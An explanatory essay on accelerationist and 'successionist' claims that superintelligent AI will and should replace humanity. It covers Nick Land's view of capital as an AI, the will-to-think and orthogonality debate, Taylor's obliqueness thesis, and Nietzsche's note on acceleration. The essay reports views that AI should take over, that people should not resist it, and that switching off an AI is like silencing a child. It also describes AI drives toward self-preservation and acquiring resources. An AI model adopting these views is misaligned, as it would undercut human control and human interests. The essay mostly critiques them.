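# The accelerationist claim that superintelligent AI will inevitably replace humanity, and the charge that it is social Darwinism

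## What is claimed, and who claims it

Some AI researchers, technologists and philosophers believe that superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, will inevitably take over from humanity. Many of them add that people should welcome it. They argue from Friedrich Nietzsche's philosophy, free markets, thermodynamics and evolution. Critics reply that this reasoning treats winning as proof of worth. They call it social Darwinism, the use of natural selection to justify the dominance of winners over losers in society. They also say that a belief in inevitability excuses decisions for which particular people are responsible.

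People on both sides often run four claims together:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence will displace humans from control of the world.
3. That would be good.
4. Nobody should resist it.

Claims 1 and 2 are predictions, while claims 3 and 4 are judgements about what is valuable and how people should act. Accepting one claim does not commit anyone to the next.

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, accepts something close to claim 1 but goes no further. In November 2026 he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. But he rejected a "handover" of society to AI, called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable, and said that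 a future with more human agency is possible if the whole industry leaves its default path. He is therefore warning about where companies are heading, not forecasting that AI will displace humans. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded to his post by calling for a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A ban makes sense only if people can still prevent superintelligence, so someone who takes the danger seriously may deny even claim 1.

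Others accept both predictions but dislike what they predict. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that an AI, he hoped a benevolent one, would then rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he was more afraid that everyone might die. He is one anonymous speaker, though Teslo found the attitude common among the people she met in San Francisco. As his remark shows, claim 2 is about humans losing control, which they may survive. Only some versions of the claim predict extinction.

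A person can also accept claim 3 without accepting claim 4. They might think that some possible superintelligence would be a good successor to humanity and still oppose the one that a careless company is about to release. Or they might think that people alive now are entitled to refuse any successor, however good. Claim 4 is also ambiguous, because "nobody should resist" can mean that resistance is wrong or that it is useless. Teslo's acquaintance had concluded that it was useless without accepting claim 3. The journalist Andy Beckett attributed both kinds of reason to accelerationists in the *Guardian* in 2017, writing that they believe either that speeding up is best for humanity or that there is no alternative. The blog Xenogothic quotes the passage in *Nowhere Fast*.

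### The main terms

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up, rather than restrain, the technological and economic processes that are transforming society. Nick Land, the British philosopher most closely associated with it, adds that nobody can restrain them for long. In his account, capitalism produces artificial superintelligence and, with it, "the human species' extinction", a phrase from an essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê, quoted in Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026). The left accelerationism of the theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams would instead use automation and other technology for egalitarian ends, such as a universal basic income and an end to scarcity. White supremacists use the word for acts of terror that they hope will push racial conflict to breaking point and clear the way for a white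 ethnostate, as Lê (2026) explains in *The no-human future*.

In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the name "Beff Jezos", and others started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that grounds accelerationism in physics and free markets. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by Beff Jezos and bayeslord, describes capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea it credits to Land in a footnote. The text asks supporters to help civilisation grow rather than slow its growth. It also declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter to the movement whether future minds run on living tissue.

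Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant intelligence. Many who hold it do not call themselves accelerationists, and writers define it differently. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "AI successionists" as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world to it even if that meant human extinction. That view is claim 3, usually with claim 4. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, counts as successionist any ideology that presents the replacement of humanity as some combination of desirable, heroic or inevitable, rather than as a catastrophe. Unlike Vox's, his definition can include people who accept replacement contentedly as inevitable but never say it would be good.

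Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, objects to the word "successionism." *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that the word draws attention to people who want autonomous machines to displace humans and away from people who want humans to become something else, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres argues that both would end with the biological species disappearing. The distinction is useful for reading Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that humanity could either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out what a successful merger would look like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Someone who chooses the merger is not a successionist in Vox's sense.

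The next step in Torres's argument is weaker. Some people hope that enhanced or digital beings will live alongside ordinary humans. Torres finds this implausible because such beings would see ordinary humans as useless and in the way. That prediction may be right, but it does not show that people who hope for coexistence want extinction. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say in public that humanity should die out.

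By the end of 2026, people in the industry were arguing about "handoverism", a related term for plans to let AI systems take charge. Amodei denied holding any such view and called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea", though he thinks handing over whole tasks is often desirable in narrower work, such as driving a car or designing a drug. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the denial in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. But Mowshowitz complains that AI companies know a handover is unwanted and have no better plan for what happens once superintelligence exists. If he is right, a company can sincerely reject claim 3 and still help make claim 2 true.

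### A short history

The idea that machines will succeed humanity is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, wrote a letter to the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, applied Charles Darwin's new theory to machinery. Butler suggested that usefulness to man plays the same role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals, and that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that people were "creating our own successors" and would in time be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people.

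Butler thought it was only a matter of time before machines ruled over humans, but he did not expect humans to die out, because the machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. He thought humans would probably be better off as domestic animals, under rulers free of jealousy, avarice and guilt. Yet he called for war to the death against every machine. If such a war was impossible, he wrote, human servitude had already begun. Much of the letter reads as satire, but if Butler meant it literally, he accepted claims 1, 2 and 3 and rejected claim 4.

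In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, whose title presents future machines as humanity's offspring. Land, a philosopher, taught at the University of Warwick, where in 1995 he and fellow philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed theory with science fiction, electronic music and the occult. Lê reports that around 1988 Land put his hopes in an insurrection against capitalism, but that by 1993 he saw capitalism's own technology as the more destructive force. He left the university in the late 1990s, moved to Shanghai and later became a leading writer of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right.

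The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys, a critic, coined the word "accelerationism"; Land did not use it for any of this. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* dates the coinage to 2008 and says Noys meant it for Land's vision of capitalism, whereas Lê traces it to a 2010 book that does not mention Land by name. Lê's account of the target is better supported. Alex Williams, writing in *e-flux* in 2013, also says Noys had in mind French theorists of the 1970s, among them Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wanted to break through the limits of capitalism by turning it against itself. Noys summed up their attitude as "the worse the better", and he made the connection with Land explicit in a second book in 2014.

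Most of the people who then took up the word were on the left. Xenogothic describes a circle of bloggers in the late 2000s who wanted to know why capitalism kept speeding up while culture and wages stood still. They hoped to push capitalism's internal tensions towards something beyond it. An accelerationist manifesto followed in 2013. Within a few years the far right had given the word its most notorious meaning. The man who murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019 headed a section of his manifesto "Destabilisation and Accelerationism". Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, judges that the left-wing movement has largely exhausted itself, and that the word survives among violent racists and, as e/acc, in the upper levels of the corporate world.

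The tweet that introduced e/acc dates from May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and e/acc's founding notes date from that July. The language of succession spread later. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", his term for an AI valuable enough that humanity should willingly hand the future to it. Kulveit's essay appeared the next month, as did a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which David A. Price named the "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reported on Price's essay. In May 2026 a Vox article introduced general readers to the term "AI successionists".

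### Who holds which claim

It is hard to tell from the e/acc label alone whether the person using it wants humanity replaced. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024) observes that for most of its online adherents e/acc seems to be a declaration of techno-optimism, in which AI remains a tool for humanity. This is an impression, not a survey finding, but Marc Andreessen's views support it. Vox counts Andreessen, a venture capitalist, among e/acc's prominent supporters because he listed its thinkers among his "patron saints" in a 2023 manifesto. He also wrote there that the machinery of technology and capital "serves us." A techno-optimist of this kind opposes slowing AI down because he expects people to stay in charge of it and to gain from it. He rejects claim 2, so claim 4 does not arise for him, though he and a successionist may oppose the same regulations.

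Land is hardest to place on claim 3. He wrote that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and the Foundation for American Innovation takes him to think it irrelevant whether this is good or bad. Lê calls his philosophy "ecstatic". Both descriptions fit a thinker who ranks the growth of intelligence above every human value. Verdon is easier to place because he expects higher forms of intelligence to win out, considers himself a post-humanist, and wants to speed up work on moving intelligence to non-biological hosts.

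Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who received the Turing Award in 2025, argued in a talk cited by the Foundation for American Innovation that it was time for humans to plan their succession. He quoted a passage from Moravec's later book *Robot*, in which Moravec called intelligent machines inevitable in the near term, barring cataclysms, and wrote that they could displace humans "from existence". Moravec was less alarmed than many because he saw the machines as progeny. Sutton makes a similar comparison in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes him likening an off-switch for AI to a button that turns off a misbehaving child, and saying that he sees nothing "sacred about human DNA".

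Faggella's position is more a proposal than a forecast. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once believed in replacement but now argues against it, summarizes the position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. That duty applies only to a "worthy" successor, so an AI without the right qualities would have no right to replace humanity.

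| | 1. Someone will build superintelligence | 2. It will displace humans from control | 3. That would be good | 4. Nobody should resist it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Land | Yes | Yes, to the point of extinction | Not by human standards, which he ranks below the growth of intelligence | Resistance cannot succeed for long |
| Guillaume Verdon | Yes | Yes, as intelligence moves to non-biological hosts | Yes | Yes; people should speed it up |
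| Richard Sutton | Yes | Likely enough that people should prepare for it | Acceptable; he compares AIs to children | Yes; people should plan the succession |
| Daniel Faggella | Treats it as a live prospect | It should, if it is worthy | Yes, if it is worthy | Only if it is worthy |
| Typical techno-optimist | Often yes | No; AI remains a tool | No | Does not arise, though he opposes slowing AI |

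## Nick Land's argument that capital is an intelligence outgrowing humanity

Nick Land's forecast that nothing human will survive the near future depends on a claim about capitalism. He holds that markets and technology together form an artificial intelligence that is already at work and that people cannot restrain for long. He first argued this in essays from the 1990s, reprinted in *Fanged Noumena*. d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* dates "Machinic Desire" to 1993, while Urbanomic places both it and "Meltdown" in the middle of the decade. The essays mix philosophy with science fiction and invented jargon, so any step-by-step account of them is partly a reconstruction. Land restated the case more plainly about two decades later in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. On his blog, *Xenosystems*, he also developed a logically independent argument about what a highly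 intelligent mind would want, which he called the will-to-think.

### Feedback between markets and machines

Land says that capitalism is a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". In positive feedback, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which corrects any departure from a set point. In the loop Land describes, firms invest their profits in machinery, which lowers costs and makes new products possible. Those products open new markets, and sales there pay for more machinery. Land takes the word "deterritorialization" from Deleuze and Guattari to describe a system's escape from any fixed state, and he says this escape is the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked about.

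The simplest negative feedback, d*x*/d*t* = −*k*(*x* − *s*), pulls a system's size *x* back towards a set point *s*. The simplest positive feedback, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, makes *x* grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Land describes something faster in "Meltdown", which lists thresholds through which culture passes: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The first gap is 256 years and each later gap is half the one before it, down to a single year. If the halving continued, the dates would get ever closer to 2012 without reaching it. Land's best-known sentence, that nothing human makes it out of the near future, comes directly after this list.

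If Land meant the dates literally, he was wrong. He may have chosen them for dramatic effect, and missing them does not refute the mechanism. But it does show that the mechanism leaves out limits on growth. Fires and epidemics are also positive feedback loops, and they stop when they run out of fuel or people to infect. Land says that his thresholds follow a "logistic curve", which describes growth that eventually levels off. To show that the feedback loop will never stop, he needs to explain why energy, materials, demand and law will all fail to limit it.

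Land is more concrete about how machines displace humans. Employers count human work as a wage cost, so they have a standing reason to replace it with machinery. "Meltdown" traces this replacement from pedals and levers, through the production line, to systems that sense what is happening and adjust to it. It calls people "a problem, drag" in a passage that adapts Nietzsche's line about man as something to overcome. The incentive is real, but by itself it explains only why people might lose their jobs. People would still own the machines and buy what they make, so Land also has to show that these owners and customers are not in charge.

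### Means that become ends

Land thinks that modern capitalism has reversed the relation between people and the economy. In his view, markets and machines began as means to human ends, but people now serve their growth. He writes that the process "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". Most people, by contrast, think of the economy as a tool. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, compares wealth to food. People want wealth for what it lets them do, just as they eat to stay alive.

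Land applies this to the rich as well. An investor who wants to turn ten billion dollars into twenty has no unmet need that the money would satisfy. "Machinic Desire" compares this investor to a servo-mechanism, an automatic device that keeps a machine on course, and dismisses "greed" as an obsolete category because accumulation does not depend on anyone's character. "Meltdown" adds that investors benefit from the system only as long as they obey its rule of maximising profit. He thought even these investors were disappearing into automated finance, with ownership spread so widely and anonymously that it hardly meant anything.

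Competition can push a firm into doing what none of its managers or shareholders would have chosen, but that is a constraint on people's choices, not a purpose belonging to capital. A forest fire also grows by consuming what surrounds it, without wanting to. Land's wording is inconsistent here, because he says both that the process has no meaning beyond amplifying itself and that its "only purpose is itself". One can restate his point without mentioning purpose by saying that the firms that last are mostly the ones that put growth first. This version keeps most of the prediction but drops the suggestion that capital has interests of its own, which someone might weigh against human interests.

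### Capital as an artificial intelligence

d'Ancona sums up Land's central idea in three words: "capitalism is AI". In "Machinic Desire" Land describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself entirely out of its enemy's resources. The enemy is humanity, and the resources include human labour, money and desire.

The less fantastic part of the idea is about prices, which combine what millions of people know and want, and direct resources accordingly. Land is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek on this point. If that counts as a kind of intelligence, capitalism had one before computers existed. Markets then paid for computers, which took over more and more of the calculating. On this account, the AI built in laboratories is a late stage of something much older. Land writes of AI that we are "being drawn out to it",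 and that it is not going to visit us in a software laboratory.

Land borrows his account of the takeover from Moravec, who got it from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, carbon molecules formed as parts of the crystals and at first depended on them completely, but gradually took over the copying until they no longer needed them. The crystals then vanished, leaving what we call life. Moravec thought that another such change was under way, and in Land's version humans are the crystals. The clay hypothesis remains unproven. Even if it is true, it is one precedent for a takeover from within, and Land would still have to show that capital is repeating it.

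One of Land's predictions about AI has aged well. In the mid-1990s he contrasted AI built from databases and rules that programmers specify in advance with "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks, which learn from examples. He expected the learning systems to advance explosively and become unpredictable. Neural networks did become the dominant approach, and their developers cannot fully predict what they will do. But this doesn't show that capital is itself an intelligence, because someone who thinks capitalism is merely the setting in which companies build AI could have made the same forecast.

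*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land's concept of capital, credits him with following real and important tendencies of capitalism, but finds contradictions in his philosophy that cast doubt on capital's supposed break from human subjectivity. One difficulty is that Land says money reprograms people's desires, yet at every point in his story people still buy, lend, invent and work. Capital therefore still depends on human desire, even if it changes what people want, and so has not yet separated itself from humans.

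The left accelerationist Alex Williams objected in e-flux in 2013 that capital was no longer even doing what Land admired. He argued that it produced "marginally improved consumer gadgetry" amid political inertia, and that its technology increasingly served the individual self that Land had expected it to dissolve. The complaint about gadgets, made years before large language models, has dated, but his remark about the individual self has held up better, since companies still sell AI mainly as something that helps its user.

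### Hyperstition

The phrase "invasion from the future" suggests that later events cause earlier ones. According to Epoch Magazine, Land upsets the ordinary assumptions that causes come before effects, that people build institutions, and that the future remains open for people to contest together. d'Ancona calls Land's understanding of time "near-mystical".

The idea of hyperstition explains how expectations about the future can affect the present without anything having to travel backwards in time. Land and his colleagues in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit used the word for a fiction that becomes real because people who take it seriously act in ways that bring it about. "Meltdown" includes an early version of the idea in the line "Nanocataclysm begins as fictional science", which refers to the engineer K. Eric Drexler's forecasts of machines that would assemble objects atom by atom.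 Nobody had built such machines, but a vivid enough description of them could attract the researchers and the money to try. Superintelligence fits the same pattern. People imagine it, investors pay for attempts to build it, the attempts make progress, and the progress persuades more investors.

Read this way, hyperstition is plausible but hard to reconcile with Land's fatalism. If a prophecy comes true because people believe it and act on it, then people can make it less likely by refusing to believe or fund it. Land could reply that enough people will always believe, but that is a prediction about human behaviour and needs evidence. He would also have to count his own essays among the causes of what they foretell, which makes them partly advocacy. In a related objection, Triple Ampersand's (2025) critique of Land calls for a philosophical culture that refuses "the promotion of destiny into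 warrant", meaning that even if something is bound to happen, that does not justify it.

### Politics as a brake that fails

Land thinks of politics as negative feedback that people apply to capital but that cannot restrain it. "Meltdown" lists political orders that he says world commerce destroyed: the Holy Roman Empire, Napoleon's blockade of British trade, the Second and Third Reichs, and the Soviet International. He calls the surviving apparatus of control the "Human Security System". Its agents include "Turing cops", police borrowed from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* who try to keep artificial intelligence in check.

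His later introduction argues that the failure comes from a lack of time, because deliberation is slow and faster change leaves less time for each decision. When institutions can't decide in time, events proceed without them, which speeds up change further. Land compares this to a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion compresses the fuel for a much larger one. Similarly, the opportunity to make decisions shrinks as the economy expands, and each process drives the other. He concludes that if a public conversation about acceleration is now beginning, it is "just in time to be too late".

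Land's list of fallen empires is weak evidence that commerce defeats politics. Allied armies destroyed the Third Reich, and the largest of them belonged to the Soviet Union, a communist state. Land also wrote in the 1990s that both fascist and social-democratic forms of government had slid into "irreversible crisis" in the previous decade, yet countries that had large welfare states then still have them. Laws do often lag behind technology, but a slow institution does not always lose to a fast industry. If a government must approve a drug before a company can sell it, the company has to wait.

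Land dismisses left accelerationism more quickly. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to separate technological progress from capitalism and speed up only the progress. Land replies that anything able to feed acceleration consistently "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", which makes him right by definition. If a socialist government did speed up technology for public ends, he would call what it was doing capital, and readers could no longer tell from the word whether markets, voters or machines were in control.

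### The will-to-think

Even if capital is out of control, someone might hope to build a superintelligence that serves human values. Many researchers on this problem accept the orthogonality thesis. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom states it, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which would turn the whole Earth into them. The thesis is alarming because it means a superintelligence need not be good, but it also leaves room for hope, since a superintelligence could have whatever goals its makers managed to give it.

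Land rejects it. He begins with the instrumental drives that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described in his work on AI: self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources, and creativity. An agent needs these for nearly any goal. In a blog post that Pollack quotes at length, Land claims that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He adds that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that everything creatures now want for its own sake began as something useful that grew out of proportion. In Pollack's account of how this would work for human morality, altruism, loyalty and love helped our ancestors pass on their genes, and we now feel them as ends in themselves.

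Intelligence is useful for every goal, so Land treats the drive to become more intelligent as the most important drive. He argues that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will beat one that holds itself back to protect some fixed goal. He welcomes that kind of contest in his essay "Hell-Baked."

Land puts the choice most sharply in a post called "Will-to-Think", which alters a story told by defenders of orthogonality. In their version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to commit murder, because he does not want murders to happen and can see that he would commit them after taking it. The story is meant to show that an intelligent agent protects its present goals. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but it may also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways that he cannot foresee without taking it. Land calls wanting this pill the will-to-think,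 and he regards refusing it out of loyalty to one's present values as choosing stupidity. He asks whether we trust anything "above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing, and says that any answer except no is self-contradictory and historically unsustainable. He also thinks that nobody can deliberate about the matter neutrally, since a person who agrees to think it over has already sided with thinking.

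### Whether useful drives are final goals

Defenders of orthogonality already accept Omohundro's drives, but deny that they support Land's argument. The paperclip-maker seeks energy and metal because they help it make paperclips, and it would stop seeking them if they stopped helping. Nearly every agent has a use for resources, but this does not show that resources are all any agent really wants.

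Even if Land is right that every final value in nature began as a useful drive, this does not close the gap, because those drives have since become final values. People use contraception and spend their lives on music, regardless of why selection originally favoured the desires behind these choices. This history explains where human ends came from, and if anything it suggests that selection can produce many kinds of ends, most of which have little to do with maximising intelligence.

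Pollack accepts that Land may be right about nature but thinks he goes beyond what he can know when he rules out any purpose outside it. Pollack also points out that Land's naturalism gives us no duty to maximise intelligence. If the universe contains no higher purpose, a person is free to choose human happiness or love of one's neighbour instead. Pollack sides with these ordinary human concerns, which Land calls "monkey business".

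The argument from competition has a similar flaw. A machine that wants to make paperclips also has a reason to make itself more intelligent, since a more intelligent machine can make more of them. It could spend centuries improving itself and delay making paperclips until it had no rivals left. Its goal would slow it down only if pursuing that goal used resources it needed to compete, and once it had won, there would be no competition left to select against it.

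A defender of Land can answer that a mind able to redesign itself would also examine its goals, and would not keep a silly one. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes this argument. It grants that intelligence does not guarantee human values, as the paperclip story shows, but rejects the assumption that "a dumb target is stable under open-ended reflection". The orthogonalist will ask why the machine would give up the target, since by its own standards making fewer paperclips would be a mistake. Calling the goal dumb applies a standard that the machine may not share.

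Part of this dispute comes from the word "orthogonality". Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as physically possible systems and as purely theoretical ones such as AIXI, an idealised agent too demanding for any real computer. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out that many readers take the word to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, which is a much stronger claim. Land's competition argument does not refute Armstrong's conclusion, because a type of mind can be possible and still lose every contest. But to predict the future we need to know which minds people are likely to build, which Armstrong's conclusion does not show and neither side has settled.

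### Gandhi's other options

Land gives Gandhi two choices, to take the pill or refuse it, but Gandhi could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent. He could first try to work out which changes in his values would be improvements and which would be damage. He could take a small dose, or let someone else go first. All of these involve thinking, and none requires him to trust an untested pill.

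Land's defenders can reply that this only delays the problem, because careful thought about ethics will change Gandhi's values. It may, but some people think hard about ethics and keep the values they started with. Gandhi can also welcome changing his mind for a reason he understands and still fear changing it as the side effect of a drug. He is using his intelligence when he thinks the offer over and declines it, so the charge of self-contradiction fails.

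The story also concerns a man who would himself become more intelligent. If a machine outgrows humanity, the people it displaces are not the ones who become more intelligent. Someone could gladly take Land's pill and still see no reason to let a more intelligent stranger replace them.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has reviewed *Xenosystems* and credits Land with inspiring many of her ideas. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor (2024) separates several claims that the debate tends to blur. "Weak orthogonality" is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist. "Strong orthogonality" is the further claim that giving an intelligent agent a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to pursue it. She formulates a "diagonality thesis" to represent Land's side, on which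 final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and diagonality. Her own obliqueness thesis is that agents' values tend to change as they become more intelligent, but do not all become the same.

Her main argument concerns the theory of ideal rationality, in which an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and ranks its options by expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. These calculations are too hard for any real agent in a complicated world. Less intelligent agents fall further short of the ideal and have less consistent preferences, so values are not independent of intelligence. But the ideal leaves much open, including the agent's starting beliefs about things it can never test and what it values in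 the first place. Two perfectly rational agents can still want different things, which counts against Land.

Taylor also argues that nobody can cleanly separate an agent's beliefs from its values by watching what it does. Suppose an agent thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 10 to it in rain and 2 in sunshine, while leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0 in rain and 8 in sunshine. Carrying the umbrella scores 6 on average and leaving it scores 4. A second agent thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but cares half as much about whatever happens in the rain. Its scores are 4 and about 2.7, exactly two-thirds of the first agent's. The same ratio would hold for any other options, so the two agents would always make the same choices. Beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, and if beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way, Taylor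 doubts that the values stay fixed. She considers this weaker than her argument from ideal rationality, because some part of an agent's beliefs might stay fixed as well.

Another argument is that people express their values in terms of what they think exists, so those values can become hard to apply when their beliefs change. Someone who learns physics and comes to doubt free will, for example, may no longer know how to apply their old ideas about blame. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate old values into a new picture of the world, and a superintelligence would presumably revise its picture more than once.

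She concedes much to Land. Her rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", almost on his diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what this figure measures. She also thinks that having a large influence on the far future requires accepting some of the changes in values that greater intelligence brings. She compares the situation to steering a boat in a strong current, where ignoring the current is as useless as not steering. She denies that her thesis implies that superintelligent machines are good or gives anyone a reason to stop trying to influence the future.

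In a comment on Taylor's essay, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how much this changes in practice. He argued that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and we could recognise only some of those values as ours, then it matters as much as ever which one people build. He thought this put Taylor much closer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading defender of orthogonality, than to Land, whose view implies that people should simply push for more intelligence.

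## Whether Nietzsche supports the accelerationists who invoke him

Land's phrase "will-to-think" echoes the "will to power" of the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900). Nietzsche used the term for the drive of living things to grow, overcome resistance and impose form, which he contrasted with a mere drive to survive. This picture of life appeals to accelerationists because anyone who accepts it will find it odd to make humanity's survival the highest goal.

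They also borrow two figures from *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, a philosophical tale that Nietzsche wrote between 1883 and 1885. Its hero, a prophet, tells a crowd that man is something to overcome, and that humans will seem to the overhuman (*Übermensch*, or "overman" or "superman") as apes now seem to humans. The crowd is not interested, so he describes what he considers the most contemptible person, the "last man", who has given up danger and ambition for warmth, health and small pleasures. The crowd begs to become last men. Marc Andreessen named the last man as an enemy in his 2023 manifesto.

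An accelerationist might cast cautious people as Nietzsche's last men and superintelligent AI as his overhuman. Nietzsche might have recognised the first comparison, since he complains in *Twilight of the Idols* (1889) that modern man is "simply too comfortable for some vices". Whether the second holds depends on what he meant by overcoming and who is supposed to do it.

### The note behind "accelerate the process"

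Accelerationists can also trace their name to a remark about Nietzsche in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), where Deleuze and Guattari ask which path a revolutionary should take. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wonder whether to do the opposite and go further with the movement of the market, "to 'accelerate the process,' as Nietzsche put it".

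They do not say where Nietzsche wrote it. *The strong of the future* (2015), an essay by the Italian research collective Obsolete Capitalism, traces the phrase to a notebook entry from autumn 1887 and prints the entry in German, French and English. The entry is number 898 in *The Will to Power*, a book that Nietzsche planned but never completed. His sister Elisabeth and his friend Heinrich Köselitz selected and arranged the 1,067 notes in the 1906 edition. The note itself is Nietzsche's, and the modern critical edition of his works includes it.

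The process in the note is the levelling of European man, by which Nietzsche means that modern society is making people more alike. He calls it "the great process that cannot be obstructed: one should even hasten it", even though he thinks it is making people weaker in will, less responsible, less sure of themselves and less able to set their own goals. He wants it to go faster because a levelled population could support a stronger kind of person, who would have an excess of the qualities that others are losing. This ruling kind would have strength to spare for beauty, courage and culture, and serving it would be the levelled population's only justification.

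Deleuze and Guattari therefore took the word "accelerate" from Nietzsche but applied it to a different process. None of them wanted acceleration for its own sake. Nietzsche wanted to speed up the levelling of people to produce a new aristocracy, while Deleuze and Guattari wanted to speed up the market's dissolution of fixed customs and territories to bring about revolution.

Some of the note's apparent support for accelerationism also comes from its translators. Nietzsche's verb *beschleunigen* means "accelerate", but Walter Kaufmann's standard English version renders it as "hasten". Pierre Klossowski used *accélérer* in a 1969 French book dedicated to Deleuze, and Obsolete Capitalism concludes that Deleuze took the word from there. The German phrase *nicht zu hemmen ist* can mean either "cannot be obstructed" or "must not be obstructed". An older English translation has "should not be arrested",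 whereas Klossowski called the process "irreversible". Someone who cites the note as a prophecy that nobody can stop the process is relying on one reading of an ambiguous phrase.

Kaufmann also translates Nietzsche as saying that the levelled population will serve a "higher sovereign species", which could suggest a new form of life. The German word is *Art*, which can mean a species or a kind, and Kaufmann translates it as "type" in the note's first sentence. In that sentence, Nietzsche says people can now "consciously will" the conditions that necessity and chance used to produce. Land expects the process to escape everyone's control, whereas Nietzsche wanted someone to take control of it.

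### From human striving to runaway circuits

Deleuze and Guattari did not think that the market would completely free desire by itself. They say that capitalism "decodes", meaning that it strips away the customs and meanings that fix how goods, money and desires may move. But it then binds what it has released with an "axiomatic", a set of impersonal rules for exchange that can absorb almost anything, including a great writer's books. They call the state in which desire would be completely free of such rules "schizophrenia". They argue that capitalism tends towards that state but works only if it keeps holding the tendency back. They call it "a serious error" to treat capitalism and schizophrenia as identical.

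Land kept part of this distinction. In *On Nick Land*, the media theorist Wark (2017) quotes him calling capital "under-developed schizophrenia", which implies that it can develop further. But he dropped the revolution. *Anti-Oedipus* may have made this easier, since *Micro politics anti oedipus and the wall of ultra liberalism* (2023) argues that the book fuses Nietzsche with Marx and puts Nietzsche first. Wark says that Land read Deleuze and Guattari through the will to power and through Georges Bataille, a French writer who modelled all economies on the sun's wasteful release of energy. Wark finds Land drawn to runaway circuits of positive feedback "as the will to power or the death drive". A circuit of money and machines can then have this drive without any organism. The will-to-think directs this impersonal drive towards more intelligence.

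Land's impersonal reading of the will to power has some basis in Nietzsche. In the note that closes *The Will to Power*, Nietzsche writes that the world is will to power "and nothing besides". He never published that note, and in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) he offered the idea only as a hypothesis. Even if the idea is true, it gives no reason to side with capital. If everything is will to power, then so are a trade union, a parliament and a law that shuts down a laboratory. Land needs some further reason to treat the market as the real expression of will to power and its opponents as mere obstacles.

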